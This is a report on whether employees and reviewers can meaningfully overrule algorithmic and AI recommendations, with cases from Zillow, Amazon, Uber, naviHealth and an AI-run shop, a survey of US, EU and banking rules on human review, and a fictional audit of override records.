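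The former employees disagree about what the add-on was. The analyst believed it reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of the home's value in 60 to 90 days. A former senior data scientist said Zillow added it to the calculated price to buy more homes, without changing the algorithm. The staff could not overrule a model if the analyst is right, whereas executives overruled both the model and the staff if the data scientist is. The data scientist's account fits better with what Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, told investment analysts: "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace." The Real Deal (2021), which reported the remark, adds that the pricing model had failed to keep up.

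Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. When it closed its home-buying business, it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter alone and announced it would lay off about a quarter of its workforce. The company said it could not predict house prices accurately enough. A backlog of repairs also delayed sales, so the add-ons may account for only part of the loss.

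The shareholders had to show that executives knew the offers were too high, so they relied on former employees who said so. The analyst also reviewed homes that had not sold and always concluded that they would have sold at his own price, but nobody can check that, and he had an interest in the answer. His account of the locked value is more convincing because the Wall Street Journal's sources also described automatic add-ons that routinely overruled the analysts.

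### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon discouraged overrides more gradually. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's goods to order and negotiate prices and promotions with the brand. The company moved much of this work to algorithms during the 2010s under a programme it called "Hands off the Wheel". Current and former employees described the change to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018).

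At first, Amazon's vendor managers could easily override the system. If a brand told a manager about a coming advertising campaign, she could order more than the algorithm had forecast. As the forecasts improved, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes. Managers had to justify any change they made, and the company's push to automate made them reluctant to try. Unlike Zillow's analysts, they could apparently still override the system, but they did so less often.

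The case for the programme is strong. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, said that expensive employees had been spending much of their time on work that software should do, and called the automated system "a better model". Staff were also glad to stop doing tedious work such as keeping inventory spreadsheets. Amazon says on its website that the aim was to automate tasks so that people could build new products, not to eliminate jobs.

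If the algorithm was usually right, making people justify overrides may have prevented many bad ones. But employees' impressions of its accuracy can't show whether the remaining overrides were worth keeping. Amazon would have needed a trial to find that out, like the one at the car-parts retailer, where overrides lost money overall but paid off on new products.

The programme may also have left staff knowing less. Around 2016, Amazon replaced negotiations over its short "lightning deals" with an online portal. A supplier entered an offer, and the software decided whether to accept it and how many items to buy. A vendor manager who no longer speaks to a handbag maker will not hear that its factory is running late or that a film star is about to carry one of its bags. Amazon could add a box to the portal for such news, but suppliers may not volunteer things that would have come up in conversation.

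TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes a presentation at which an employee, Tim, asked whether staff were working themselves out of a job. The presenter eventually conceded that the automation programme would reduce human involvement. The programme later spread across the whole retail organisation.

### Uber's reviewers

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, which ended their work for the company. The drivers asked for information about how Uber had reached these decisions. European data protection law gives people additional rights when a decision with serious effects is fully automated, so the dispute depended partly on whether the people who reviewed the software's output had any real influence on the decisions. In the pricing and purchasing cases, by contrast, employees objected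 or at least voiced an opinion.

Uber said that human teams had reviewed the decisions, Personnel Today reports. A lower court accepted that people had been sufficiently involved, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The barrister Jacob Turner (2023) explains that the decisions were therefore solely automated in law, even though a person had taken part.

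Uber's reviewers, who belonged to its Risk team, had the formal power to keep a driver on, but they seem to have had little information beyond what the company's systems gave them. A driver might have had an innocent explanation for an odd route or a cancelled trip, but a reviewer could learn of it only by asking. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples of the team speaking to drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. That page is a weaker source than Turner's note because it wrongly says the court found the review meaningful.

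The ruling depended on what Uber could show about its process, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review. Uber might have defended itself better with records showing which flagged drivers the team had cleared and which facts had changed the reviewers' minds.

According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers, but not to a fourth. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not properly complying with the order to explain its decisions, rather than for the poor quality of the review.

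A health care case gives more detail than the Uber case about what employees risk by departing from an algorithm's output. In 2023, the medical news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home, and told its staff to keep actual stays within 1 percent of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to STAT. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that the company did not use it to decide what to cover.

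Zillow assessed its analyst on the accuracy of his valuations, which gave him a reason to object when he thought an offer was wrong. A naviHealth employee with a target for agreeing with the algorithm would worsen her own record by acting on a disagreement, even if she was right that a patient needed another week.

### The dismissal that an AI store manager recommended

In August 2026, several news outlets, including The Star in *A real-life Terminator* (2026), reported that an AI had fired a human employee. The research startup Andon Labs had spent four months testing whether an AI agent could run a shop in San Francisco with minimal human help. The agent, Luna, had a company credit card and internet access, and had hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employed them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. People therefore kept the formal power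 to dismiss them.

Luna, an AI store manager that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy for the shop but later lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded only with warnings and additional training. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, someone had to tell Luna to look up the policy.

*AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) describes what happened next, based on reports of the shop's internal logs. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its records and reassess the situation, and Luna recommended a formal warning. A human manager then described earlier offline conversations with the worker about performance and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. After this, Luna recommended dismissal. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

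The headlines gave Luna too much credit, because people at Andon Labs could have refused the dismissal and had more information than the software. Refusing would probably have had few consequences for them, although it would have interfered with an experiment in letting an AI run the shop. Many human managers would also have dismissed someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts, so the case reveals little about whether the staff would have stopped Luna from dismissing a good worker.

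The change from a warning to a dismissal is more important for other firms. The manager supplied private information, as a good reviewer should, but also asked a leading question. There is no sign that the manager was seeking a particular result, but a manager in another firm who wanted to get rid of someone could keep adding criticisms until the system recommended dismissal, then present the recommendation as an independent judgment. If the firm logged only the final recommendation and decision, the manager would appear to have deferred to the AI, when the manager had in fact made the decision.

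## What laws and bank supervisors count as real human review

A firm's legal duties can depend on whether a person really took part in a decision, which is why Uber told a court that a human team had reviewed its drivers' cases. Some laws exempt a firm from certain duties if a person made the decision, while others require it to appoint a reviewer and give her certain powers. Both kinds of law need a test of real review, and most tests start with the reviewer's authority. They differ more on how much knowledge and time she must have, and on whether the firm may punish her for disagreeing.

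### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about individuals in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. A firm has duties under it only if a system's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

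The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their central provision. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that she

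- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

It also helps if the employer decided against the system's output. If the software ranked a candidate first and the manager rejected him after an interview, the ranking is unlikely to be the reason he was rejected.

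In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks through the candidates' work samples, interviews them and sees the AI's score for each. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if there is evidence of her review. If she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has nothing to rebut it with. If she holds the interviews but keeps no notes, her review is real but her employer may struggle to prove it.

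The Anthropic trial supports the presumption, because many participants followed the agent and still regarded the recommendation as their own. A manager's sincere statement that the score did not sway her is therefore weak evidence.

The list for rebutting the presumption is less convincing, because it covers how she worked and not how much the score influenced her. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment had the résumés and could reject the AI's choice, but they still followed its bias. An employer could have documented both facts as partial evidence that the AI had no material influence.

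The Colorado Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Software that condenses each job interview into a paragraph without scoring anyone might be excluded. But a summary that leaves out a candidate's best answer could hurt the candidate as much as a low score would.

### The review that a rejected applicant can request

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, it must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the system's role within 30 days. The candidate can then ask for a person to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" with it. The right applies only as far as a review is commercially reasonable.

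Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the draft filed in August, this second reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. She should know the subject well enough for the seriousness of the case. Upper management must not steer her decision, and the firm must protect her from retaliation. The firm would also keep a record of her authority and training, the evidence available to her, and her written reasons.

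Two of the draft's examples show how much a "meaningful" review can vary. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Running the software again would not help because it would still not have the investigation's result, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, and confirms the refusal without looking at anything else.

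A reviewer who treated the bakery's loan like the credit card would find the credit model working correctly and learn nothing about the roadworks. To get the fuller review, the baker would have to know that the roadworks mattered and mention them in her request. The draft relies largely on the applicant to supply the information the system lacks, which is reasonable when she has it and knows what the system used.

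### Objections and the court case

Business groups argued that the presumption would also apply to people who had made up their own minds. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to an October version in which the presumption depended partly on whether the output matched the final decision. Crenshaw wrote that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accurate tools.

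The objection has some merit. Suppose a recruiter judges 90 percent of applicants correctly and the software judges 95 percent correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 86 percent of applicants even if she never sees the software's output. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the software influenced her decisions.

The adopted wording that Staney quotes is triggered when the employer has reviewed the output, which is easier to establish and closer to the real concern. A recruiter who would have reached the same conclusion anyway still has to prove it, but somebody has to carry the burden of proof, and the employer knows far more than a rejected applicant about how it made the decision.

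The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted a higher threshold, with a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act where a person keeps full authority over the decision (CCIA, 2026). Formal authority would then have been almost enough to keep a tool outside the Act, and a recruiter who approved every suggestion unread would have met the condition.

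The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay raised the opposite concern, commenting jointly that firms could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. The August draft offered two standards for independent human judgment, and the second was easier for firms to satisfy, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The attorney general's office chose the second standard for its October version, with the Chamber's support.

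Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that firms also complained about the timetable. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise does not bind the office later.

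Nobody is enforcing the Act for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original 2024 AI law, and the US Department of Justice filed its own complaint. A federal court blocked enforcement of that law on 27 April 2026, according to the compliance firm KPA. The legislature replaced the law in May, but the suspension also covers the new one, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

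Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, so a rejected applicant gets no new right to sue. A firm will have 60 days to correct a violation. It may therefore be years before a court decides how much evidence of independent review is enough.

### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply to fewer systems. A system falls under them only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output for a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must

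- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These rules don't apply to an employer's tool if the employer meets all three conditions, according to the employment law firm Littler. An employer that fails any of them must give people notice and information about the system. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions, including one for some hiring tools.

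If software shortlists 10 applicants, a recruiter who reads their applications and can reject any of them can pass the test for those 10, but not for the applicants the software left out. Littler concedes that real involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. An employer in that position has to accept the duties that come with automation or find another way to shorten the list.

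California does not list time as a condition, but a reviewer with twelve seconds per file can't analyse much relevant information, so she could still fail the second condition. A firm could defend itself more easily in California than in Colorado, because California does not presume that an output the reviewer saw influenced her. Unlike Colorado's, California's rules also exempt most small firms, since they cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million or that handle or sell a lot of personal data.

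Neither state's test for the original decision protects the reviewer from her employer. A loan officer who has authority, expertise and enough time could pass both tests even if her manager blames her for every override that goes wrong.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European law also had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

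Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court's ruling on Uber depended on much the same question of whether human review was more than token.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman had asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had arrived at her score, and the agency gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and that the lender made the decision.

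The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it could have replied that it hadn't made any decision.

Under the ruling, whether a bank's human review counts depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score in practice, not just on whether an employee stands between the score and the refusal. This test is close to the economists' idea of real authority. The Court set no percentage threshold. A bank whose officers follow a score in 97 of 100 cases may be relying on it heavily, or its officers may have good evidence of their own that usually points the same way. To show which, the bank would need examples of low scores that its officers overruled and the facts that persuaded them.

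Consumers gained a related right on 20 November 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. When a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness, they can ask for human intervention and request a review of the decision. These rights belong to individuals, so a bakery that is a limited company can't use them, though a baker who borrows in her own name may be able to use the GDPR.

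### What the AI Act asks of vendors and employers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the firm that uses it. High-risk uses include recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, and assessing an individual's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer or bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

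The shift manager whose regional office restores the original roster every evening shows why both articles are necessary. Her software lets her swap workers, so the vendor may have met its obligations, but her employer has not given her the authority to make lasting changes. If the scheduling system counts as high-risk, the employer's failure falls under Article 26, and a better override button would not fix it.

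Neither article sets a minimum time per case, although a firm that gave a reviewer 300 files an hour would struggle to claim that it supported her. Neither protects her from a bad appraisal after an unpopular override. The emphasis on awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, because a recruiter who knows about the bias can still be unable to see from one pair of good candidates that the software favours white applicants.

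These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The GDPR therefore remains the main European law on the quality of firms' human review for another year.

### Protection for the person who refuses

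The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that oversight can fail because operators fear the consequences of overriding an output, particularly if the system later proves right. Others feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with specialised data.

The paper's example of missing authority is the British exam algorithm of 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how it used the algorithm. A pricing analyst who can comment on a recommended price but not change it is in the same position.

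The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The firm would then design its safeguards as if the system were running alone. Colorado has a similar presumption but uses it to decide which firms have duties. The EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a firm breaks no rule by ignoring it.

One EU law, the Platform Work Directive, does protect reviewers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform must employ enough reviewers to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's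 account.

Under these rules, a reviewer on a team like Uber's could clear a driver whom the software had flagged, and the company could not lawfully discipline her for it. If she were later passed over for promotion, she might still find it hard to prove that this decision was the reason. It is also unclear whether "adverse treatment" would include a bonus scheme that rewards everyone for speed and so pays careful reviewers less.

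The protection covers people who oversee the systems of labour platforms, but not loan officers, store managers or supermarket buyers, who face the same imbalance between the blame for overriding a recommendation and the blame for following it.

### How bank supervisors treat overrides

Privacy and AI laws mostly address the danger that people override too little. Bank supervisors have long also worried about overrides themselves, because a loan officer who ignores the score may be doing a friend a favour or chasing a sales target. In American banking, approving an applicant whose score is below the cutoff, as the officer does with the bakery, is a low-side override, and refusing one whose score is above it is a high-side override.

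In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that shaped how American banks handle models. It treated overrides as evidence about the model, so banks were to examine the reasons for them and track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides were frequent or consistently improved on the model's results, the model probably needed revision. In the bakery case, a bank following this advice would learn that its data should include road closures.

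The guidance also listed incentives, competence and influence as what makes criticism of a model effective. These are close to the incentive, information and standing that a reviewer needs, and the guidance mentioned pay as a way to support incentives. But the list applied to the specialists who test a model, not to the officer who disagrees with one result.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank that uses an agent to write up loan applications therefore has less direct guidance than one that uses an ordinary credit model. It must still obey the lending laws, and American examiners check overrides for signs of discrimination. If a bank's officers override low scores for white applicants but not for Black applicants with similar files, those decisions are evidence against the bank.

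EU law sets stricter rules for banks that use their own models to rate borrowers and calculate how much capital they need. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who must approve the override. They must record each override and analyse how the affected loans perform, including separately for each person responsible. Where a bank uses statistical models, its staff must take into account relevant information that the models leave out.

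That last duty gives the officer who knows about the roadworks stronger support than most AI laws do. It also applies to loans to companies, which the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on creditworthiness do not cover. Someone who does not directly benefit from granting the loan must approve a business borrower's rating. This prevents an officer with a bonus tied to loan volume from making the final decision on the rating, but it can also mean that the person who decides has not met the customer.

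Tracking each officer's results can mislead a bank if the numbers are small. Suppose an officer makes 12 low-side overrides a year, and each loan has a 10 percent chance of default. She will have two or more defaults in about a third of years by chance alone. A manager who sees two defaults may conclude that the officer's judgment is poor, and the officer may stop overriding. The rule requires the analysis but does not prevent a bank from drawing conclusions from too few loans.

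The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that a bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model and act if staff exceed it. A high rate may indicate a weak model or careless staff. If the bank responds only by telling its officers to override less, it will lose both the overrides and the warning they give of these problems.

### Which conditions the rules cover

The table compares what each set of rules provides for the reviewer.

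| Rule | Authority | Knowledge | Time | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, original decision | Yes | Expertise and substantial other information | Yes | No |
| Colorado, later review (August draft) | Yes | Training and knowledge of the subject | Only a deadline | Yes |
| California | Yes | Can interpret the output; analyses other information | No | No |
| GDPR guidelines | Yes | Competence; all relevant data | No | No |
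| AI Act | Yes | Competence and training | Only general "support" | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Competence and training | Enough staff | Yes |
| EU bank capital rules | Bank names who may approve | Facts that the model omits | No | No |

Authority appears in every row, perhaps because a firm can easily grant it in one sentence of a job description and an inspector can easily check it. Time and protection are harder for the firm to provide. Protection is also harder to verify, since managers rarely record that they penalized someone for overriding a recommendation.

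The rules in the knowledge column also differ in what information they call for. Colorado, California, the GDPR guidelines and the EU bank rules all direct the reviewer to information other than the score. The AI Act's oversight articles concentrate on understanding the system. That understanding helps a reviewer interpret a score but doesn't supply any facts the system lacks, so a firm could train its reviewers thoroughly and still leave them with only what the system shows them.

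### Prices and suppliers

The laws on automated decisions protect individuals who might lose a job, a loan or a home, and leave out most of what a pricing analyst or a buyer does. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Colorado's Act does cover different prices or terms if they are likely to limit a person's access to something like housing or credit. The August draft includes the example of a tenant whose software-set deposit was $2,500 when others had paid as little as $1,500. The Act doesn't cover the price of a jacket or a bag of coffee, even if the software has made a mistake and nobody in the shop can correct it.

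The RealPage settlement and California's law on coerced prices regulate pricing software to protect competition, and neither gives a store manager the right to overrule her head office. New York requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't require shops to have anyone who can change that price.

These laws apply even less often to supplier choice, because the party harmed is usually a company. If software drops a family-owned parts maker from a list of approved suppliers after misreading one late delivery, the owner generally can't demand a human review under the GDPR or the Colorado Act. The supplier may have rights under its contract, and public bodies must follow procurement law, but a private firm can usually stop ordering without giving a reason.

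There is a case for leaving these decisions to firms. A retailer that overprices its coats loses sales and has good reason to find out why, whereas a bank may never learn that it turned away a good borrower. Requiring a documented independent review of every price would also be impractical for a retailer with as many products as Zalando. But the person who sets prices may not share the firm's interest in getting them right. The buyer who expects a strike at a supplier has no legal protection if she orders extra and the strike is called off, so her freedom to overrule the system depends on how her employer has defined her role, targets and pay.

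## Auditing with records: decision rights, override logs and pay

A firm can use its own job descriptions, screenshots, pay plans and log of past decisions to check whether its buyers, store managers or loan officers are able to overrule an AI recommendation. An executive team should take one decision at a time and list who could refuse a recommendation, compare the effort of accepting it with the effort of overriding it, work out whether past overrides were worth making, and then find out what happened to the people who made them.

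### Guidance from data protection authorities

Several data protection authorities have published advice on such audits. The advice covers decisions about individuals, such as loans and hiring, but most of its questions also make sense for decisions about prices and suppliers.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggested in 2019 that firms produce regular monitoring reports. According to the legal website Data Protection Report (2019), these should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations still involve people inconsistently in automated decisions.

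The consultation version of the Dutch data protection authority's guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), asks firms to check how often reviewers go against the algorithm, what obstacles they meet and whether they suffer for it afterwards. It treats the number of overrides only as a starting point for further investigation. The final version, published in July 2025, also calls for monitoring with metrics such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

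The Dutch authority soon applied this guidance to the country's tax administration, the Belastingdienst. The administration had more than 100 tools for selecting cases for extra attention, and it reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority told it to examine whether that intervention was meaningful. In its response, the administration summarised the concern as meaningful intervention that was sometimes missing or that it had not yet been able to demonstrate. A firm that asks its departments whether a person reviews each decision will probably get similar assurances, which it would then have to check.

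The most practical document for a records audit is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Organisations can use it to check whether they record and analyse all overrides, measure how often reviewers detect errors, and examine a fixed share of their decision logs, for example 10 percent. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions as a self-assessment and warns that it is not a formal compliance test. The checklist sets no target for overrides and doesn't compare the harm from a missed error with the harm from a mistaken override, so a firm has to supply those figures itself.

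### Who could refuse the recommendation

Larkfield, a fictional chain of garden shops, uses an AI system that recommends a supplier for each order. A buyer can accept that supplier or choose another. To find out who can refuse a recommendation in practice, the executive team makes a table with a row for each role and columns for standing, information and incentive. Every entry must cite a document or a screen, because a manager's assurance that buyers are free to disagree is not evidence.

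| Role | Standing | Information | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Partly. Purchasing policy: decides alone up to $20,000, needs approval above that | Yes. Call notes: speaks to suppliers every week | No. Pay plan: loses a $250 monthly bonus if she overrides more than 5% of recommendations |
| Category manager (the buyer's boss) | Yes. Purchasing policy: may approve any change | No. Approval screen: shows prices and the buyer's reason, but no delivery history | Only to save money. Pay plan: bonus depends on purchase prices |
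| Warehouse supervisor | No. Access list: has no account in the purchasing system | Yes. Goods-in log: records late and damaged deliveries | Yes. Monthly targets: late deliveries push her over her overtime budget |
| Purchasing director (the executive sponsor) | Yes. Job description: can change any order or rule | No. Dashboard: shows monthly totals | Yes. Appraisal goals: answers for empty shelves |
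| Vendor (the model owner) | No. Contract: can change the ranking but not an order | Partly. Data list: has past delivery dates but no news from suppliers | No. Contract: earns a higher fee if buyers accept more |

Nobody at Larkfield has the authority, the information and the incentive to overrule the AI's recommendation. On orders up to $20,000, the buyer lacks only the incentive, so Larkfield could fix this by removing the 5 percent limit from her pay plan. On larger orders, she would also need a higher approval limit, or a category manager who can see the delivery history and has a reason to care about it.

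Two people can also combine what they have. If the warehouse supervisor tells the buyer that a supplier's chairs keep arriving with cracked legs, the buyer can act on it. Larkfield should count this only if messages or meeting notes show that it happened, so a shared mailbox that has received nothing in six months doesn't count.

When documents disagree, as they often do, the firm should go by what happens in practice. If the policy lets the buyer change any order but the screen rejects her change, she has no authority over that order. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees at once that a monitoring system has blamed the wrong employee for poor work, but has never been told how to correct it. The manager's job description might not reveal this problem. A quick test is to ask each reviewer to show, on her own screen, how she would override the next recommendation.

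In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) suggests also looking for less obvious pressure. For example, an organisation may have invested so much in a system that people hesitate to question it, or it may limit how many decisions they can dispute. Larkfield's pay plan contains such a limit, although whoever wrote it may have thought of it as a target for using the software well.

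The table goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, when somebody changes the approval limits, or when a buyer takes over a colleague's suppliers and no longer has time to call them. The EDPS checklist therefore includes re-evaluating oversight whenever an organisation updates the system.

### The effort of accepting and of overriding

Larkfield next measures what each choice requires of the buyer. It can make most of the comparison from screenshots and policies, but it has to watch people work to learn how many minutes each choice takes. The Dutch consultation document advises going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented cases if necessary, to estimate how long a decision takes.

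| | Accepting | Overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 9 |
| Written reason | None | At least 50 words |
| Approval | None | Category manager, above $20,000 |
| Time after checking the case | A few seconds | 20 minutes |
| Effect on the bonus | None | Loses $250 if she exceeds 5% |

Larkfield can learn little from these figures until it compares them with the buyer's working day. She receives ten recommendations each morning and has an hour for them. Checking a supplier's recent deliveries and current stock takes six minutes, so checking all ten would leave her no time to override any. To make a single override, she has to accept four recommendations unchecked.

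Staffing records alone can show that a workload is impossible. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which comes to about 21 pages a minute.

Targets for speed make this worse, even if nobody intended them to affect overrides. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system called Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices. Many employees processed them without a proper review, according to EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). An auditor could have found the conflict by comparing the job description with the performance targets.

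Larkfield should time more than one kind of refusal. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks separately whether a person can disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available. A buyer disregards a recommendation by leaving the order open, overrides it by choosing another supplier, and reverses it by cancelling an order already sent. Larkfield may find that the buyer can easily do the first two but usually can't reverse an order in time, because suppliers accept cancellations only within two hours and the news that would change her mind usually arrives the next day.

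Some of the extra work of overriding is useful. A written reason helps the model owner learn what the system lacks, and an approval can stop a buyer from favouring a friend's company. Larkfield could keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance by replacing the 50-word minimum with one sentence, filling in the new order automatically, and also asking for a reason on a random 5 percent of acceptances. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly recommends that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. Such answers are only moderate evidence of independent thought, since participants in the Anthropic trial often justified their choices with the agent's arguments.

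### Reading the override log

The log must contain enough information to reconstruct each decision. According to *ComplianceAtlas*, a complete entry identifies the system and its version, the time, the input, the output, any risk flags and the person who operated the system. To evaluate overrides, Larkfield also needs the buyer's final choice, her reason, the order that was sent and how the delivery turned out. The version matters because an override in January may have corrected a fault that the vendor fixed in February.

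A log can also miss disagreement when a buyer changes the inputs instead of overriding the recommendation. If a buyer lowers a supplier's reliability rating until the system recommends another supplier, and then accepts that recommendation, the log shows an acceptance. Larkfield should therefore search for inputs changed shortly before a decision, and for cases in which the buyer ran the system more than once.

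As a quick first check, People Managing People recommends counting the documented overrides in three kinds of decision over the past six months. If there are none, it considers the most likely explanations to be that the system was so good that nobody found a reason to disagree, or that people have only formal authority to overrule it.

A third explanation is that there were too few cases. If a system gets one in 200 recommendations wrong on average, a department that receives 200 in six months has a 37 percent chance of seeing no wrong ones. Zero overrides is more worrying in a department with 10,000 recommendations, or in one where customers and suppliers kept reporting errors.

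High agreement is just as ambiguous. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of further domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises the question of whether the officers still judged for themselves. To answer that question, an auditor would need to know how often the system was wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

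Larkfield's log for March covers 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 were wrong. The firm's five buyers overrode 50 of the 1,000, so they agreed with the system 95 percent of the time.

| | Buyer followed | Buyer overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was right | 905 | 35 | 940 |
| Recommendation was wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The buyers caught 15 of the 60 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 25 percent. They missed the other 45 and rejected 35 good ones, so Larkfield made 80 wrong decisions, 20 more than if it had followed every recommendation. An executive who looked only at accuracy would stop the overrides.

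The two kinds of mistake do not cost the same, however. When the system recommends a supplier who can't deliver, Larkfield loses spring sales, so a buyer who catches the mistake saves it $10,000. When a buyer wrongly rejects a good supplier, Larkfield pays about $2,000 more elsewhere. The 15 catches saved $150,000 and the 35 mistaken overrides cost $70,000, for a net saving of $80,000.

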